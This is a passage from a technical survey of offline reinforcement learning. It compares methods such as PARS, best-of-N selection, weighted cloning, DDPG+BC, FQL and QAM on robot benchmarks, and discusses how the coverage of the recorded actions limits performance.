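PARS, the method in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, changes the values instead of restricting the search. It distinguishes unrecorded actions inside the convex hull of the recorded ones, where the network interpolates between known values, from those outside it, where the network's extrapolation is unconstrained.

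To see where this trend leads, the paper trained an unrestricted policy to maximise values learned from four datasets. The recorded actions averaged 62% to 84% of the maximum length, while the policy's actions averaged 94% to 99%, close to the limit of what the robot could do. Layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of each layer of the network and is a common remedy for runaway values, hardly changed this.

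Since the data can't show what happens outside the hull, PARS is designed to keep the values there below the best value inside. It makes two changes to TD3+BC to do this.

The first is a penalty on infeasible actions, which the robot cannot perform in any state, such as a motor command of 500 when the limit is 1. The program trains Q for these actions towards the lowest possible return, r_min/(1 − γ), which is −100 for a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.99. No real policy uses these values, so errors in them do no harm, but training on them makes the network's estimates fall as actions move towards the infeasible region. A straight line from −0.25 at a = 0.4 to −100 at a = 100 falls by about 1 per unit of action. That slope is enough to reverse the search's outward movement without changing the values much inside the feasible range. PARS samples the penalised actions at 100 or 1,000 times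 the limit or beyond, because penalties close to the limit distorted the values of feasible actions and lowered performance.

The second is to multiply all rewards by a large constant while using layer normalisation. If a network approximates a curve with five flat steps, making the curve five times as tall makes the errors five times as large, so training has to produce finer steps. Layer normalisation keeps the network from getting the same effect by stretching its inputs. A network with finer resolution treats unrecorded actions as less similar to recorded ones, so raising the value of a recorded action raises the values of unrecorded actions less.

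The paper illustrates this with a toy function known only inside a disc. With layer normalisation and rewards multiplied by 100, the predictions outside the disc are low, which is wrong because the true function keeps rising there. PARS is designed to accept such errors. In the worked example, it would miss the gain at 0.9 in order to avoid the possible drop after 0.5.

The table gives average scores, with the best of eight other methods in the third column of numbers.

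| Datasets | TD3+BC | Implicit Q-learning | Best other method | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant mazes (8) | 20.5 | 50.7 | 60.6 | 81.6 |
| Of these, the two "ultra" mazes | 0.0 | 13.8 | 15.6 | 58.9 |
| Robot hand (8) | 64.7 | 69.3 | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Locomotion (12) | 58.2 | 59.9 | 76.3 | 77.3 |

The lead is large in the mazes and small in locomotion. PARS also uses between four and ten critics, and tuning it involved trying about ten combinations of settings, which requires testing policies. A single combination reportedly works well across the mazes.

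The paper also applied both changes to implicit Q-learning. Reward scaling raised the score on one ultra maze from 13.3 to 36.6, but adding the penalty then raised it by less than a point. The penalty's small effect makes sense because implicit Q-learning never uses the value of an action outside the data. PARS scored 66.4 on that maze. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from letting the policy search beyond the recorded actions, but the two methods also use different numbers of critics.

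PARS does little about unrecorded actions inside the hull. In the earlier example, the recorded actions −1 and +1 steer around an obstacle and have high values, while the unrecorded action 0 drives into it. A value network that interpolates between −1 and +1 may give 0 a high value too, and the cloning term pulls the policy towards their average, which is 0.

### Sampling several actions and taking the best

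Best-of-N selection is a more limited search. It leaves the policy as a plain clone, samples N actions from it and executes the one with the highest estimated value. IDQL and RISE use this method, and *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) still uses it, drawing its candidates from a cloned flow policy.

If the clone proposes an action with probability p, the chance that it appears among N candidates is

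```
1 − (1 − p)^N  ≤  N p
```

An action with p = 0 therefore never appears, however large N is, and selection makes any other action at most N times as likely. The KL divergence from the clone is then at most log N, which is why *Value Flows* (2025) describes the procedure as an implicit KL constraint. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) studies the same procedure for choosing among a language model's answers and gives a tighter bound of log N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 32, the tighter bound is 2.5 and log N is 3.5.

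When the best action is rare, choosing among sampled candidates can restrict the policy more than weighting does. An action with a probability of one in a thousand appears among 32 candidates 3% of the time and among 128 candidates 12% of the time. Reaching a 90% chance of including it takes about 2,300 candidates. In the earlier three-action example, weighted cloning with α = 5 chose an equally rare action 98% of the time.

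The same maximum can also be used to train the values. *EMaQ* (2020) trains Q on the expected value of the best of N sampled actions at the next state. With N = 1 this gives the behaviour policy's values, and as N grows it approaches Q-learning over the actions the behaviour policy can take, so N has much the same role as τ in implicit Q-learning. In the x/y dataset, where one recorded exit in ten at the junction is the quick one, the learner switches from x to y at N = 21. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (2022) explains, *EMaQ* simplifies the deep version of batch-constrained Q-learning, which also shifts each sampled action slightly towards higher Q. The shift is unnecessary with enough samples from a good model of the behaviour policy.

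The support limit holds exactly only for a perfect clone. A neural clone sometimes proposes actions unlike any in the data, and drawing more candidates makes this more likely. If 1% of proposals are bad actions that the critic overrates, at least one appears among 4 candidates 4% of the time and among 32 candidates 28% of the time, and the critic will tend to choose it.

Lin and colleagues saw success rise and then fall in this way on the task with two cubes, using values from implicit Q-learning.

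| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, % | 5.3 | 69.3 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 62.4 |

Choosing at random among 32 candidates succeeded only 6.7% of the time, so the gain came from the critic's ranking. The best number of candidates, N, depends on the task. It was 16 on a button puzzle, and finding that value required testing the policy.

They also measured how far trained policies drift from the data, by the share of actions that fall outside the region containing about 95% of a clone's actions. A cloned diffusion policy placed 6.8% of its actions outside this region, a version of TD3+BC placed 16.8% outside, and a version of CRR, which uses weighted cloning, placed 31.3% outside. The CRR figure is surprising for a method that trains only on recorded actions, but part of it may come from the policy favouring rare recorded actions, which would also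 fall outside the region. Best-of-N leaves the clone unchanged, so the critic's errors can affect which proposal it picks but not what the clone proposes. Lin and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that its performance is capped when good actions are missing from the data or extremely rare in it.

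## On which datasets does the limit cost performance?

Limiting which actions a policy can take does not hurt performance if the recordings already contain the actions the task needs. Benchmark scores rarely show whether they do, because two competing methods usually differ in how they learn values and in their type of policy network, as well as in whether they can take unrecorded actions. The more informative experiments keep the value function the same, or at least the type of policy, and change only the extraction rule, the step that turns values into a policy.

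### One value function, three extraction rules

Park and colleagues did 15,488 training runs of this kind in eight environments. They chose value-learning methods that need no policy, such as implicit Q-learning, so they could train one value function and extract several policies from it. The three extraction rules were advantage-weighted cloning, best-of-N selection from a plain clone, and DDPG+BC, which follows the value gradient and adds a cloning term. They varied the amount of data for the value function and for the policy separately, and tuned each rule for every combination of the two amounts.

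The table gives the averages over all those combinations with implicit Q-learning values. Each row has its own scale.

| Dataset | What it records | Weighted cloning | Best-of-N | DDPG+BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exorl-walker | Exploration with no task in mind | 99 | 140 | 191 |
| exorl-cheetah | Exploration with no task in mind | 71 | 77 | 101 |
| gc-antmaze-large | A noisy expert walking to many goals | 51 | 58 | 58 |
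| antmaze-large | A noisy expert, tested on one goal | 12 | 24 | 17 |
| kitchen | A noisy, biased expert with a robot arm | 80 | 75 | 86 |
| d4rl-walker2d | A partly trained two-legged robot | 73 | 68 | 81 |
| d4rl-hopper | A partly trained one-legged robot | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| gc-roboverse | A robot arm seen through camera images | 23 | 14 | 20 |

On exorl-walker, weighted cloning scores about half as much as DDPG+BC with the same value function. The two are level on d4rl-hopper, and weighted cloning is slightly ahead on gc-roboverse. With a different value function, however, DDPG+BC leads on gc-roboverse, 16 to 13. Across both kinds of value function, DDPG+BC did at least about as well as weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings.

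Varying the amounts of policy data and value data separately shows how much each rule uses the value function. On gc-antmaze-large, weighted cloning improved mainly with more policy data, regardless of α. DDPG+BC did the same when its cloning term was strong, but improved mainly with more value data when the term was weak. Park and colleagues conclude that weighted cloning doesn't fully use the value function, and advise practitioners never to use weighted cloning.

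Only one of their three explanations for the gap, confinement to the convex hull, concerns the limit. The other two, that a few transitions dominate at high α and that the whole dataset is memorised, concern overfitting. The table's averages include runs on small datasets, where overfitting is worst, so the 92-point gap on exorl-walker can't be attributed to the limit alone.

Best-of-N can roughly separate the two, because it only chooses among actions sampled from a clone. On gc-antmaze-large it matches DDPG+BC, so the clone's samples already included good enough actions and weighted cloning failed to select them. On exorl-walker it recovers 41 of the 92 points. The separation is only rough because the clone was Gaussian, so its samples can include actions that were never recorded.

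### The same question on OGBench

Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, compared extraction rules for flow policies on 50 OGBench tasks. Their own method, FQL, trains a flow policy as a plain clone. A second network then learns to turn the same starting noise z into an action in one step, by maximising

```
Q(s, a(z)) − α ‖a(z) − a_clone(z)‖²
```

As in TD3+BC, the penalty depends on distance, so the policy can take unrecorded actions.

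"Flow Q-Learning" compares its method, FQL, with advantage-weighted cloning of a flow policy (FAWAC), best-of-N sampling from a cloned flow policy (IFQL), and a version that passes the value gradient back through every step of the flow (FBRAC). The table gives success rates in percent, with five tasks per group.

| Tasks | FAWAC (weighted cloning) | IFQL (best-of-N) | FBRAC (gradient through the flow) | FQL |
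|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large ant maze | 6 | 28 | 60 | 79 |
| Giant ant maze | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Medium humanoid maze | 19 | 60 | 38 | 58 |
| Large humanoid maze | 0 | 11 | 2 | 4 |
| Ant dribbling a ball | 12 | 33 | 16 | 60 |
| One cube | 81 | 79 | 79 | 96 |
| Two cubes | 5 | 14 | 15 | 29 |
| Scene with several objects | 30 | 30 | 45 | 56 |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 6 | 19 | 14 | 30 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 1 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
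| Average | 16 | 30 | 29 | 44 |

Weighted cloning with a flow policy comes last or joint last in every group except the one with a single cube. However, the 28-point gap between it and FQL does not isolate the effect of the limit. Implicit Q-learning also clones recorded actions with advantage weights, and with a simple Gaussian policy it averaged 23 on the same tasks. On the large ant maze it scored 53, compared with 6 for the weighted flow policy. Best-of-N, which can only choose among actions the clone proposes, beat FQL in both humanoid mazes and on the 4×4 puzzle. The critics also trained alongside the policies, so a poor policy may have led to poor value estimates.

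*Q-learning with Adjoint Matching* (January 2026) provides a cleaner test. Its method, QAM, trains a flow policy using the critic's gradient at the final action, carried back through the steps that turned noise into that action. If training converges, the policy follows the same formula as weighted cloning, in which the behaviour policy μ is a factor. QAM and FAWAC therefore have the same target policy, and neither should take an action that μ never takes. Over 50 OGBench tasks, with the same ensemble of ten critics, FAWAC scored 8 and QAM scored 44. The limit can't explain this gap because it applies equally to both methods. They differ in how well they find the policy that the formula describes, and in how that policy then affects the critic.

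A variant in the paper, QAM-E, relaxes the limit by letting another network shift each component of QAM's action by a small, bounded amount. The average rose only from 44 to 46, but some tasks changed much more. Success rose from 0 to 39% on the 4×4 button puzzle and fell from 18% to 3% or less in the giant ant maze. FEdit, another method that shifts a clone's actions, scored 34% on the puzzle, where best-of-N scored close to zero. These puzzle results are the best evidence on OGBench that missing actions can be the obstacle.

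The results on the 4×4 puzzle have a rival explanation. The policies in these manipulation tasks output five actions at a time, and *Q-Flow* (2026) suggests that inaccurate values for these sequences are the likely bottleneck on that puzzle and on two cubes. Outputting sequences also tightens the limit, because a tabular policy could then recombine only whole five-step sequences.

Small differences between papers mean little here. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) reran QAM under its own training schedule and got 35 over 50 tasks instead of 44. The difference between FAWAC and QAM is four times that 9-point gap. But a strong critic can make the choice of rule matter less. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested one critic-learning method with an FQL-style policy and, separately, with best-of-N selection, and found it competitive in both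 cases.

### Near-expert recordings

If the recordings show an expert doing the task, the good actions are there by definition. OGBench has little data of this kind. As *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) points out, its recordings show free movement through mazes and unstructured play with objects, and not solutions to the test tasks. D4RL, however, has expert recordings of a simulated robot hand. Park, Li and Levine report these scores on them:

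| Expert data | Plain cloning | Weighted cloning (FAWAC) | Best-of-N (IFQL) | FQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a door | 105 | 103 | 104 | 104 |
| Moving a ball | 108 | 105 | 104 | 107 |
| Hammering a nail | 127 | 118 | 117 | 125 |
| Turning a pen | 110 | 118 | 139 | 142 |

Searching improves performance substantially only on the pen task, and best-of-N achieves nearly all of that gain by choosing among actions a clone proposes. On the other three tasks, plain cloning does as well as any other method. Searching can hurt when the recordings are human demonstrations. On the pen task with these demonstrations, plain cloning scored 71, weighted cloning 67 and FQL 53.

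Near-expert data often lack variety. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) varied the random noise in the actions of an expert moving a cube. The learned policy succeeded 99% of the time with enough noise and 6% of the time with none. A perfect expert never drops the cube or misses it by a centimetre, so its recordings don't show how to recover from those mistakes.

The authors interpret this as a need to cover more states. Noise does add states, but it also adds different actions at similar states, which gives the value function actions to compare. The clean recordings fail even though each action in them is good, so the experiment shows that coverage matters more than the quality of each action. It does not separate the effect of covering more states from the effect of covering more actions.

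### Mixed recordings that cross

In mixed data, good actions are spread over many trajectories, and the learner has to find and join them. The value function usually determines how well it performs on such data.

On antmaze-large, all three extraction rules scored zero with one-step values, and 12, 24 and 17 with implicit Q-learning values. Park and colleagues call this dataset an exception to their finding that extraction matters more than value learning, because its trajectories are long and it gives a reward only at the goal. Best-of-N scored highest, so these runs give no evidence that the ant needed actions beyond those in the data.

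Fixed-length value updates can prevent a method from finding a good path, as they did in the x/y dataset. Zheng and colleagues show the same effect on a 4×4 grid, where a later penalty leads the walker to avoid a useful first move.

Random outcomes cause the opposite error. OGBench includes a maze with teleporters that send the ant to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. HIQL, which learns values for states but not for actions, succeeds 91% of the time in an ordinary maze of the same size and 42% in this one. Contrastive RL, which learns values for actions from the outcomes that followed them, falls from 83% to 53%. This is the bias towards lucky outcomes that affects methods which choose states, and it shows that the bias lowers success rates in simulated robot tasks.

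The way a policy is extracted still matters on mixed data. With contrastive values on gc-antmaze-large, weighted cloning scored 37, best-of-N 51 and DDPG+BC 58. Best-of-N therefore closes two-thirds of the gap between weighted cloning and DDPG+BC without searching along the value gradient. The QAM paper's results on the large ant maze also suggest that extraction matters, since FAWAC scored 17% and QAM 81% even though the ideal policies of both obey the same limit.

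### Exploratory recordings

The evidence that the limit costs performance is strongest for exploration data, where good actions are rare. The two exorl datasets come from agents that sought out unfamiliar situations without regard to the later task of running. Each contains ten million transitions with very diverse actions. The gap between weighted cloning and DDPG+BC was widest on these datasets, and raising α as far as 100 did not close it on exorl-walker.

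An idealised example shows why α doesn't help. Suppose a robot has six motors, each with a command between −1 and 1, and the recordings chose every command uniformly at random. Suppose also that Q rises at the same rate k with each command, so the best action sets all six to 1. Write x for αk. A policy that outputs the weighted mean then gives each motor the command

```
coth(x) − 1/x
```

and the effective number of transitions behind that mean is the dataset's size times (tanh(x)/x)⁶.

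| x | Command to each motor | Effective transitions out of 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1,950,000 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 13,300 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10 |

At low α the policy averages good and bad commands and stays near the middle. At high α it gets close to the right command, but it effectively learns from ten transitions, too few to cover all the situations a running robot meets. The dataset may well contain good commands for each motor, but rarely one that is good for all six at once.

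A policy that follows the value gradient needs no recording of the extreme action, because the slope of Q at ordinary actions already points towards it. This works only if the slope continues beyond the well-covered region, which it apparently did on the exorl tasks. The limit and overfitting are hard to separate here because changing α to avoid one leads to the other. ANQ, which searches near each recorded action, also made its largest gains on poorer data.

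The limit may not explain the poor results on OGBench's exploratory datasets. These datasets record an ant that changes direction at random every ten steps, with a lot of noise in its actions. The recordings cover the mazes well, but the best of six methods reached a success rate of only 37% in the medium maze and 10% in the large one. Nobody varied only the extraction rule on these datasets, but value error seems the more likely cause, since any route to a distant goal has to be pieced together from many short, aimless stretches.

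### Sparse or fragmented recordings

When data is sparse because the dataset is small, overfitting is the first problem. On the smallest gc-antmaze-large dataset, weighted cloning overfitted at α = 3, while DDPG+BC performed very well with a moderate setting of its cloning term.

Fragmented datasets may contain many recordings, but each covers only a short stretch. OGBench's "stitch" datasets contain walks of at most four maze cells, and reaching a goal can require joining up to eight of them. The table gives success rates in percent on the large ant maze for methods trained to reach a given goal.

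| Method | Long walks | Short fragments | Random exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 24 | 3 | 0 |
| Contrastive RL (one-step values) | 83 | 11 | 0 |
| GCIVL (implicit values, one policy) | 16 | 18 | 10 |
| HIQL (the same kind of values, two policies) | 91 | 67 | 4 |

Contrastive RL does nearly as well as HIQL on long walks but fails on the fragments, because its values describe what followed within each recording and no fragment reaches a distant goal.

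The comparison between GCIVL and HIQL is closer to a test of extraction. HIQL uses the same kind of value function but has two policies, one that chooses a nearby subgoal and one that chooses actions to reach it. Both are trained by weighted cloning, so HIQL doesn't search for new actions along the value gradient. It still raises success on the fragments from 18% to 67%, and in the medium maze from 44% to 94%. Far from the goal, one step changes the estimated distance very little, so errors in the values can easily hide the difference between a good step and a bad one. A subgoal many steps ahead changes the estimate more. *OGBench* suggests another reason for the gain, that two policies with simpler jobs generalise better to new situations.

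In the giant maze, even HIQL's success rate drops from 65% when trained on long walks to 2% when trained on fragments. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* uses a search instead of a policy to choose subgoals. The method learns to estimate how many steps separate any two states, groups nearby states into clusters and links clusters that are close enough. A shortest-path algorithm then picks the subgoals. On the task that depends most on stitching, this raised the best score from 1.0 to 88.3. Some of the links join states that no trajectory connected, so the gain could come from better planning over long distances, from the new links or from both.

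If a dataset has a gap that no recorded actions cross, the limit is necessarily the main constraint on performance. Deleting two moves from the 5×5 grid created such a gap. These benchmarks provide little evidence about such cases because their designers tried to supply enough data to make every task solvable. A set of hospital records may lack the data needed to solve a task.

### Poor actions in unfamiliar states

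A policy can also score badly because it ends up in states unlike any in the recordings. Park and colleagues consider this one of the main reasons for poor results. They base this on the earlier finding that, in many tasks, further online training improved accuracy only in the states the policies reached when they ran.

The error on recorded states stayed flat, but it may still have been large. The policies in this experiment came from weighted cloning, which could also fail to improve on recorded states because the data contained no better actions there. New attempts could fix this only if they revisited those states and tried different actions.

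The same paper reports a smaller but more decisive experiment, in which two plain clones were trained to reach goals in the large ant maze. One received the ant's position as two coordinates. The other received each coordinate passed through 32 smooth step functions, which preserves exactly the same information. The two clones matched the expert about equally well on both recorded and held-out states, but they differed greatly in performance and in accuracy on the states they actually reached. Neither used a value function, and both learned from the same recorded actions, so the difference must come from how each clone generalised to new states.

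One remedy is to collect more varied data. Park and colleagues recorded experts acting with different amounts of noise in an ant maze and in the pen task. More noise made the recorded actions worse but generally improved performance.

The other remedy is to correct the policy while it runs. The simpler version shifts each proposed action up the value gradient, as the previous section described. The second version, test-time training, keeps updating the policy on the states it meets, with the value function frozen:

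```
maximise  E_s [ Q(s, π(s)) − β KL(π_offline ‖ π) ]
```

The average covers both recorded and new states, and the KL term keeps the policy close to the one learned offline. Both corrections beat plain implicit Q-learning and best-of-N on many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin. The right step size for the simpler version ranged from 0.0003 in the kitchen environment to 1 on the exorl tasks, and finding it requires trial runs.

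Either explanation could account for these gains. Following the value gradient in an unfamiliar state may correct a poor action from the policy network, but it also lets the policy take actions that aren't in the dataset. A fairer test would apply the correction only in states close to the data, then only in states far from it, and compare the gains.

### Adding the policy's own attempts to the data

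The limit is specific to each dataset. If a robot runs the learned policy, records what happens and trains again on the larger dataset, the set of recorded actions can grow, which can improve the best stitched policy.

On the 5×5 grid, the best route through recorded moves takes eight moves. If the walker slips and steps diagonally from (1,0) to (2,1), adding that move to the dataset shortens the best route to seven. A second slip, from (2,2) to (3,3), shortens it to six. But a walker that keeps repeating the eight-move route perfectly records nothing new. Finding new moves requires a source of variety, such as random noise, a network that generalises imperfectly or a person who steps in.

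With continuous actions, ordinary noise is enough. Take the earlier example with a value of −(a − 0.9)², where weighted cloning could not get past the recorded action 0.4 offline. Now let the policy start at 0.3 and act with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. In each round it makes many attempts, clones them with weights exp(10A) and starts again from the new mean. For exact values, the new mean is

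```
m_new = (50m + 9) / 60
```

Each round moves the mean a sixth of the remaining distance to 0.9, so it reaches 0.4 after one round, 0.48 after two and 0.80 after ten. If the true value dropped sharply beyond 0.5, attempts there would turn out badly and get low weights, so the policy would stop near 0.5, whereas an offline search would get no such feedback.

When AWAC moves from recordings to practice, it adds the new attempts to the dataset and continues training with the same loss. After this practice, it reached success rates of up to 98% with a simulated robot hand.

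Larchenko's clothes-folding system of 2026 works in a similar way on a larger scale. After an initial period of plain cloning, several programs run at once. Some fetch the latest policy, fold garments in simulation and upload the results. Another downloads the new attempts, recomputes the advantages over all attempts so far, trains for about a thousand steps and publishes an updated policy. It recomputes the advantages because an attempt that was above average for an early policy may be below average for a later one. Each batch's share of the training mix also shrinks by 2% per round, so it halves in about 34 rounds.

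During the loop, the policy sometimes developed habits that further training didn't change. Larchenko then went back to a policy from a few days earlier and trained it on everything collected since, including attempts by the newer policies. Larchenko did this three times during the simulation round and reports that it reliably broke the habits.

The original demonstrations contained no failures or recoveries, so the policy had nothing to copy once a garment had crumpled. Larchenko tried to add recoveries by loading saved failures into the simulator and manually steering the arms for a few seconds until the policy could take over. This was difficult in simulation and helped little, so in that round the policy mostly did not learn to recover from a failed fold.
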